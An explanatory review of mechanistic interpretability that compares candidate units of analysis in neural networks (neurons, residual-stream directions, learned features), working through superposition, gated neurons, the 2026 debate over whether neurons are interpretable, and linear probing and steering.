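# How the Choice of Basic Unit Shapes What Interpretability Finds in Neural Networks

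## Why a network has to be divided into parts before it can be explained

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how its internal numbers lead to its outputs. The branch called mechanistic interpretability does this by taking the network apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps, which are to break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. The later steps depend heavily on the first. A researcher who starts from single neurons ends up with a description of each neuron, and anything the network stores across many neurons will be hard to recognize in those descriptions or missing from them.

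Nobody knows in advance how to divide a network into parts, because developers design the training procedure but training sets the network's parameters. The architecture has obvious units, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, but these were designed for efficient computation, and Sharkey and colleagues judge that none of them matches the network's natural divisions. Individual neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to be spread over several layers.

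### What is inside a transformer

Most networks studied in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, is a useful reference for size. Oskin (2026) trained several models of that class in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, each with 12 layers, about 125 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

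Such a model first looks up each token in a table and gets a list of 768 numbers. This list is the start of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer's attention heads then move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, uses these weights to average vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream. The layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768. The 3,072 outputs of the nonlinear function are the outputs of the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, compares the stream with one direction for each token in the vocabulary and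 turns the results into a prediction.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the stream and σ is the nonlinear function. The simplest choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The matrices W and the offsets b are weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The activations, which are the lists of numbers the network holds at each layer, are computed anew for each token. Because layers only add to the stream, its content at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

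### When a coordinate means something

A researcher can inspect all of these numbers, but that doesn't show what they represent. For example, printing the 768 entries of the residual stream for any token doesn't show which entries belong together, or whether the 412th represents anything. There is even a good argument that single entries of the residual stream should not represent anything.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that every component reads from the residual stream through a matrix and writes back through a matrix. If the whole space is rotated and all of those matrices are rotated to match, the network's outputs stay the same although every coordinate has changed. In a two-dimensional example, the stream holds (1, 0) and a later layer reads it along (1, 0), giving a dot product of 1. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees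 turns each into (0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still 1. The information that was in the first coordinate is now spread equally across both, which makes no difference to any later layer.

Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so the choice of axes is part of the computation here. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron stands for, but does not guarantee that concepts line up with neurons.

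Experimental evidence mostly supports the rotation argument. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, took a language model with 200 million parameters, replaced its normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, and multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The loss barely changed, and by far less than it does when the model is retrained from a different random seed. But in a typical layer of their trained models, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates reached extreme values somewhere in the test text, which the argument does not predict. If the directions learned in training were unrelated to the axes, large values would have been spread over many coordinates.

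After ruling out normalisation and rounding error, they provisionally blamed Adam, the usual optimizer. Adam scales the update to each weight by that weight's own gradient history, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Later work supports this explanation. A LessWrong forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a thought experiment in which you rotate a network's parameters, train it, and undo the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, ran a version of this inside attention heads, using transformers that began as the same function stored in different coordinates. The transformers stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam.

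The outliers look like a by-product of training. *S2D* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that rotating the training basis removes them without reducing performance. But according to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), they generally work as a module for predicting common tokens. A few stream coordinates therefore do have a function that can be described.

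The rest of the frame looks arbitrary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and finds that their residual streams differ approximately by a random rotation. Oskin likewise found that two models trained from different seeds represented concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, but shared the directions that the unembedding reads. To explain the residual stream, researchers therefore need a way to find its meaningful directions other than examining its coordinates one at a time.

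### Three concepts in two dimensions

Single neurons can be hard to explain even in an MLP block, where the axes are privileged. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Units that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic.

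The best-known explanation is superposition, which holds that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Neurons certainly outnumber the dimensions they write to. Elhage and colleagues (2021) point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions could have written to the stream.

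The arithmetic is easiest with three concepts, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Give each concept an arrow of length 1 and space the arrows 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two arrows is −0.5. We store some concepts by adding up their arrows. We read one back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's arrow and applying a ReLU.

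| Concepts present | Stored vector | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, the recovery is exact because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are present, each halves the other's signal. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the stored vector is the same as for an empty input. The example also shows how polysemantic units could arise. The first coordinate is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it doesn't correspond to any single concept.

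Whether this packing reduces error depends on how often the concepts occur together. Suppose each is present independently with probability p, always at strength 1, and score the readouts by their total squared error. The triangle's error is 0.5 when two concepts are present and 3 when all three are, which averages to 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give A and B an axis each, drop C, and always guess C's average value, for an average error of p(1 − p). The two averages are equal at p = 1/3. If each concept is present half the time, the triangle's average error is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for dropping C. If each is present one time in a hundred, the triangle's is 0.00015, and dropping C gives 0.0099, about 65 times as much. For rare concepts, the error from packing is roughly proportional to p², because it arises only when concepts occur together, while the error from dropping a concept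 is roughly proportional to p. This is why superposition needs sparsity, meaning that each concept is absent from most inputs.

Small trained networks behave similarly. In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress artificial features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. A linear network never used superposition. A network with a ReLU at the output didn't use it either when the features were dense. It gave each of the most important features its own dimension and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network began to represent more features than it had dimensions, first by arranging them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other shapes, including triangles and pentagons.

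Packing also affects the weights. In the triangle, the effective connection between A and B is −0.5. Someone reading the weights might conclude that A suppresses B, but the connection exists only because the two share a space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such interference weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole network.

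Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the network predicts perfectly in that context and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even though no directions overlap. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and researchers dispute how far it applies to neurons in particular.

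### Five candidate units and four tests

Researchers have proposed five main kinds of part. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block and outputs a single number. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space whose presence researchers take to represent a concept. An SAE feature is one entry in the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a few entries at a time. A parameter component is a piece of the weights, learned so that all the pieces sum to the original weights and few of them are needed on any one input. A free-text description is the output of an activation reader, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe their content in words.

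No single score ranks the ways of dividing a network. Bricken and colleagues looked for one while tuning their autoencoders but found none satisfactory. A measure of total information did not track how understandable the results seemed, so they used a mix of metrics and manual inspection. In practice, researchers rely mostly on four tests.

One is reconstruction: how well the units, put back together, reproduce the original activations or outputs. A common version runs the network on the rebuilt activations and compares its loss with two reference points, the loss of the intact network and the loss with those activations removed. Barez and colleagues give the formula

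loss recovery = (L_rebuilt − L_removed) / (L_original − L_removed)

which is 1 if the rebuilt activations serve as well as the originals and 0 if they are no better than nothing. All the neurons of a layer taken together pass perfectly, since they are the activations. That does not make any of them easier to understand.

This is why researchers are interested in sparsity, or how few units a given input needs. An explanation that lists 3,000 active parts is hardly easier to understand than the network itself. But sparsity is only a proxy for being understandable, and a researcher can push it too far. Sharkey and colleagues note that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own entry. It would then reconstruct each data point from a single unit without explaining anything about how the network works.

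A more direct test is to describe what activates the unit. A person or a language model looks at inputs on which the unit is active and writes down what they have in common, and a second reader then uses the description to predict where the unit will be active on new text. Good predictions are encouraging, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that they establish only a correlation, and that automated description scores can be high even on random structure.

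The remaining test is to intervene on the unit by suppressing it, amplifying it, or replacing its value with the one it takes on another input, and then see whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts. This is the usual way to check faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Units that do well on the other tests can fail this one. Joshi and colleagues cite the case of a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, that detects a concept accurately even though pushing the activations along the same direction does not reliably change the output. Even a successful intervention can leave the explanation incomplete. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that steering along it cannot rule out other structures in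 the network that may also influence refusal.

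## Individual neurons

Neurons are the most obvious candidate for a basic unit because they are already part of the network, so finding them doesn't require training a second model. Interpretability research began with neurons and mostly moved on to learned features after 2023. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. Their argument depends partly on how neurons work in current language models, which is a little more complicated than the weighted sum and ReLU described above.

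### Inside a gated neuron

Recent language models mostly use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiplies them, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the formula for a whole MLP block as

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where x is the residual stream as it enters the block and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In SwiGLU, a common version, σ is the function SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range from −0.28 to 0.

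For a single neuron, the dot product of the stream with the neuron's gate weights gives a number g, and the dot product with its up weights gives a number u. The activation is a = SiLU(g) × u. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is its column of W_down. This vector doesn't change once training ends, so the neuron can only ever add more or less of the same vector, or subtract it. With g = ±3 and u = ±2, there are four cases:

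| Gate value g | Up value u | Activation a | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 5.72 w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −5.72 w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.28 w |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | 0.28 w |

When g is well below zero, the gate is closed and very little gets through. When the gate is open, the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs add opposite vectors. A ReLU neuron can be active only in the positive direction. Some researchers therefore treat each sign of a gated neuron's activation, or pole, as a separate unit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that g is seldom negative in most neurons, so the first two rows are the usual cases. But Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing gated neurons, point out that all four sign combinations can occur and that they sometimes have quite different functions.

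The two poles also respond to different inputs. While the gate is open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly g × u. A small push to the stream raises this product fastest along the direction

u × (gate weights) + g × (up weights)

If g and u are positive and about equally large, that direction is the sum of the two weight vectors. If u is negative instead, the activation grows more negative fastest along the gate weights minus the up weights. The sum and difference of two vectors of equal length are perpendicular, so when the gate and up weights are about equally long, the two poles respond to unrelated directions in the input. An audit that combines the two poles will therefore make a neuron seem more polysemantic than either pole is.

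*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) suggests that two sets of input weights let a neuron respond to two separate signs of the same concept. Across 12 language models, it finds many neurons whose gate and up weights are almost at right angles but still seem to represent the same concept. Such a neuron activates strongly only when both signs are present. The study also compares what neurons read with what they write. In the early and middle layers, many neurons detect a direction in the stream and add more of it. In later layers, neurons tend more towards reducing the direction they detect.

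### The evidence against neurons

Doubts about using neurons as the basic unit began with examples such as a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, it also responds to cat legs, and nobody has found a feature that the cats and cars share.

Systematic scores looked just as bad. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two from 2023. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their small one-layer language model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL and then predict the neurons' activations from those descriptions. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.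 Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is the network's most natural computational unit but not a natural unit for human understanding.

These scores depend heavily on the measure. In an older experiment published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, people judged whether they could quickly find a clear hypothesis for what activates a neuron. They could for 35% of the neurons in ordinary models, about twenty times OpenAI's figure. Both the models and the question differed between the two studies, as they do between the figures from 2023 and those from 2026.

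That experiment tested a new activation function called SoLU, which raised the share from 35% to 60% without any loss in performance, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. So the architecture alone can make neurons easier or harder to explain. But the experimenters also found evidence that SoLU hides some concepts that don't line up with neurons, by making them very small and letting a later normalisation step enlarge them again. In such a network, weak activations still carry information even though the strong ones look easy to explain.

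Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, as in the four-context example in the previous section. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another way this could happen, in which a network has no more concepts than neurons but represents them along directions other than the neuron axes. Most of the field, however, took polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition and turned to learned dictionaries. This view is still common. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) describes the neuron basis as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context.

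### Cammarata's second look at the old examples

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the evidence against neurons as the basic unit, including the OpenAI study and a circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. He and Chris Olah found the circuit in Inception v1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they took to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit with the structure they described.

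He also explains the last layer of Inception v1 differently, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. In his account, flaws in the architecture overloaded the later layers, and weak visualisation tools made their neurons look even less interpretable. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in single neurons when they lack capacity, the smallest versions should have had the most neurons of this kind. Instead, the small versions had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions split into neurons for particular cars.

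This is good evidence about one family of image classifiers. For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The 90% depends on what counts as a job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One of his examples, a neuron for the *Titanic*, activates strongly on text about the ship and more weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Whether it has one job or several depends on how far down the list of activations the auditor goes and how broadly they define a topic. The auditing tool can also mislead, because it uses only the text before an activation. It missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came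 just before the word "boat". When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

He thinks the exact percentage matters less than why several things share a neuron. He attributes the sharing to what he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron starts responding to inputs close to what it already detects, then to inputs close to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

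If most mixed neurons arise through recursive generalization, they are much less of a problem than they would be under superposition. Concepts in superposition share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the others, whereas with recursive generalization you can follow the associations from one concept to the next. But an inventive auditor can find a chain of associations between almost any two topics after the fact. The best protection is to watch the chain form during training, which Cammarata did for some neurons, including the least legible ones he could find in a retrained Inception v1. An auditor of a finished language model still has to judge whether the concepts are related, so the 90% figure is best treated as an experienced researcher's estimate until someone repeats the audit with fixed rules.

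### What happens without the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests some of this. It lists three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be a bad unit. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role of their own, the inputs that strongly activate a neuron might be too varied to describe briefly, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires.

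They worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that runs on every token.

For the first test, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each forward pass. The loss rose by 2.9%. If a model's loss were 2.0 in natural-log units, a 2.9% rise would take it to 2.058, and the geometric mean probability it gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6%. According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their effect on later computation when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

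This partly answers the worry about thresholds. If weak activations hardly affect the output, a neuron's description can leave them out without missing much. However, the loss is an average over all tokens, so an ability that the model uses on one token in a thousand could disappear without changing the loss much. At least one kind of weak activation seems to matter more than its size suggests. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, in which the gate and up values are both negative, as in the last row of the table above.

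The second test was about roles. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest, and the others had only a few. One Colorado neuron, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

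Two kinds of text that look unrelated to a reader count as one mode if the network handles them in the same way, so a neuron can have fewer modes than topics. That seems reasonable for a method meant to explain the network's computation, but it also means that the low number of modes doesn't directly contradict the low scores of 2023, which were based on how the activating texts looked to a rater.

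For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described them, and Tigges and colleagues checked the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy because even a description as loose as "American places" would often be enough to tell text about Colorado from random text.

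Simulation is a harder test, in which the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token. When the neuron was strongly active, the predictions could undo 73% of the reversible damage from switching it off. In the last test, input synthesis, a model used the description to write new text that would activate the neuron. The text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly, but weaker evidence that they capture what activates it moderately.

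All of these tests depend on the text the researchers use, which testingthewaters (2026) criticises in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. People study a network's internals largely to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text may fail where people most need them. The post proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, glitch tokens (rare tokens that make models behave strangely), patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, and attempts to get round its safety training. It also suggests that an explanation should, at a minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

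Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, mention 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Other units may have the same problem. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes that a unit should explain the model's internal activity accurately and stay clear when the text changes, and reports that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both requirements.

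### Sparsity at other sizes

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured it in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

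In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed per token went up, because the total number grew much faster than the share fell, increasing 36-fold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
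|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share of active neurons suggests that neurons become more selective as models grow, which fits Cammarata's account. But someone trying to explain everything the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token would still have 286,000 active neurons to go through. Explaining a single behaviour may require far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed only about 100 neurons to control subject-verb agreement.

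The way inneratom-ai sets the budget may slightly exaggerate the increase. Larger models start from a lower loss, so a budget of 2.9% of that loss is smaller in absolute terms and therefore a stricter standard.

The study also recalculates the original result. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept all of the shared expert. When the shared expert is included, inneratom-ai finds that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. These percentages imply that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer, more than the 320 included in the 7.8% figure. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss, which is still sparse but about one and a half times the original 7.8%.

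In mixture-of-experts models, the router may account for some of the neurons' interpretability. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), compared expert neurons with dense ones using k-sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only k neurons. The expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap widened as the router chose fewer experts. They suggest treating a whole expert as an interpretable module, because the router sends it only a restricted set of related tokens.

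But a neuron that receives only a narrow range of text may look selective whatever it has learned. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method that uses no information about the experts. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models comes from sorting the tokens. Descriptions of expert neurons can still be accurate, since an expert never processes the tokens that the router sends elsewhere, but results from experts may not carry over to dense models. The result also can't explain Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B is dense and has no router. inneratom-ai hasn't run the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

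### Judging neurons by what they write

Most of the studies so far examine what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They read its output vector with the J-lens, which translates vectors in the stream into words.

One of their examples is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", the word that both prompts call for. Judged by its inputs alone, it would be a classic polysemantic neuron, because password cracking and the New Testament have little in common.

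This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative (the second row of the table), so the vector it adds is −w. Its positive activations all occur with the gate closed and are usually small. An automated description of when the neuron activates, the kind much earlier research relied on, doesn't mention John, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed the neuron's function.

Shone and Dunlap find that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure and OpenAI's 1.7% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that neurons went from almost never interpretable to almost always interpretable. Each neuron writes along one fixed vector, so it can fire in many unrelated contexts and still add a single concept. It adds unrelated concepts only if the vector itself mixes them. Such mixing was rare in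 the sampled cases, but this result doesn't measure how many kinds of input make a neuron fire.

An explanation of a model's behaviour needs to cover both what a neuron adds and when it adds it. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" helps explain one answer, but predicting when it will do so requires a description of its inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which tests neurons as practical tools, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a context-gated steering vector. The gate and up weights set the context, and w is the steering vector.

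They also answer two other objections to using neurons as the basic unit. One is that representations change from layer to layer, so a vector written in layer 5 might mean something else in layer 20. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The other objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. They agree, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still see how the model recalls it, though not from any single neuron.

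### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

If neurons are mostly clean, that seems to conflict with the previous section's argument that networks need superposition. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, because a network with plenty of spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

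One reason is noise. In the triangle example, storing three concepts in two dimensions caused errors whenever two of them occurred together. If a network had superposition in both places, its neurons would take their inputs from a stream that already contained such errors, and packing several concepts into each neuron would add more. Linsefors argues that the total interference would be too large, and that correcting it probably wouldn't be worth the capacity required.

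Another reason is that the stream needs compression much more, since far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions.

The last reason is that VPD, a method that breaks a network's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more active components than neurons. This argument depends on VPD finding all the components, so it is supporting evidence at best.

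Linsefors's view fits the 2026 results well and would explain why neurons can look clean while the stream's coordinates look arbitrary. It would also mean that both sides of the dispute are partly right, because the superposition researchers are describing the stream and Cammarata is describing the neurons. But the argument is theoretical, and Linsefors presents it as a current belief. Factual knowledge is the hardest case for it, since language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Shone and Dunlap's finding suggests how they could do this without superposition. If a fact depends on several neurons that each represent a broader concept, different combinations of the same neurons can represent many facts.

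### What neurons leave out

Even a complete and accurate catalogue of neurons would cover only part of a transformer. Attention heads have no neurons, and an MLP neuron reads the residual stream at only one token, so any information it receives about the rest of the text must come through attention. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) gives the example of a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A description of that neuron can be correct without explaining how evidence from earlier words reached it. The paper fills this gap by combining several attention heads into a single linear summary of the surrounding text and working out from the weights how the summary affects each neuron.

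Connections between neurons are also hard to interpret, because of the interference weights described in the previous section. Turner and colleagues point out that two components that never interact on real data can still have a large weight between them, and that this problem would remain even if every component were perfectly interpretable.

Describing neurons individually also leaves a gap when many neurons share a concept. If a model recalls a fact through dozens of neurons, their separate descriptions don't show which of them matter together or what their outputs add up to. The sum exists only in the residual stream, where it mixes with the original token vector and everything the attention heads have written. To learn what the stream contains at that point, a researcher has to look for directions in it.

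## Directions in activation space

The triangle example stored concepts by adding up their arrows. Methods for reading the residual stream usually assume that activations are sums of the same kind, with each concept's vector scaled by how strongly the concept is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here h is the activation, m is the number of concepts, zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the text, and aᵢ is that concept's representation vector, which is the same for every text. Real activations would fit this only roughly.

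Garg and colleagues call this linear representation. They separate it from linear accessibility, the assumption that a dot product can recover each strength. For that, every concept needs a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ · h is close to zᵢ. Substituting the sum for h gives

bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all other concepts j

The readout is accurate if bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ is close to 0 for the other concepts. The representation vectors don't have to be at right angles to each other.

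Researchers often treat linear storage and linear readout as one claim, the linear representation hypothesis, but the two assumptions justify different tools. If a network stores concepts linearly, you can change a concept by adding a vector to the activations. If it also allows linear readout, you or a neuron in the next layer can detect the concept with a dot product.

### Four operations on a small example

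Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two concepts, cat and happy. Suppose their representation vectors in two dimensions are

a_cat = (1, 0), a_happy = (0.6, 0.8)

A text with neither concept then has the activation (0, 0), a text about a cat has (1, 0), a happy text has (0.6, 0.8), and a text about a happy cat has (1.6, 0.8).

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights that researchers fit to labelled examples. A least-squares fit to these four texts gives the cat probe b_cat = (1, −0.75), which outputs exactly 1 when there is a cat and 0 when there isn't. Using a_cat itself as the probe would give 0.6 on the happy text with no cat in it. The trained probe points in a different direction from a_cat so that the contribution from happiness cancels out. The probe for happiness is (0, 1.25).

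Another way to find a direction is to take a difference of means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Here the difference is (1.3, 0.4) − (0.3, 0.4) = (1, 0), which equals a_cat because half the texts in each group are happy. If all the cat texts were happy and none of the others were, the difference would be (1.6, 0.8), a mixture of both concepts.

Researchers can steer with a direction v by replacing h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. They can also project v out by subtracting the component of h along v. The table shows both operations, first with the representation vector and then with the probe vector.

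| Operation | Before | After | Cat readout | Happy readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a_cat | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Add b_cat | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.05) | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| Project out a_cat | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |
| Project out b_cat | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.96, 1.28) | 0 | 1.6 |

Adding a_cat adds a cat to the happy text without changing the happiness. Adding the probe vector also raises the cat readout, but it almost erases the happiness, so a perfect detector can be a poor steering vector. Both projections also have side effects. The way to remove the cat without side effects is to measure its strength with the probe, which gives 1, and subtract that multiple of a_cat.

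### How many concepts fit

Both readouts can be exact with two concepts in two dimensions, but some interference is unavoidable when there are more concepts than dimensions. Garg and colleagues work out how many concepts can share a layer if every readout must be within some error ε of the concept's true strength. This must hold for any text in which at most k concepts are present, with strengths between −1 and 1.

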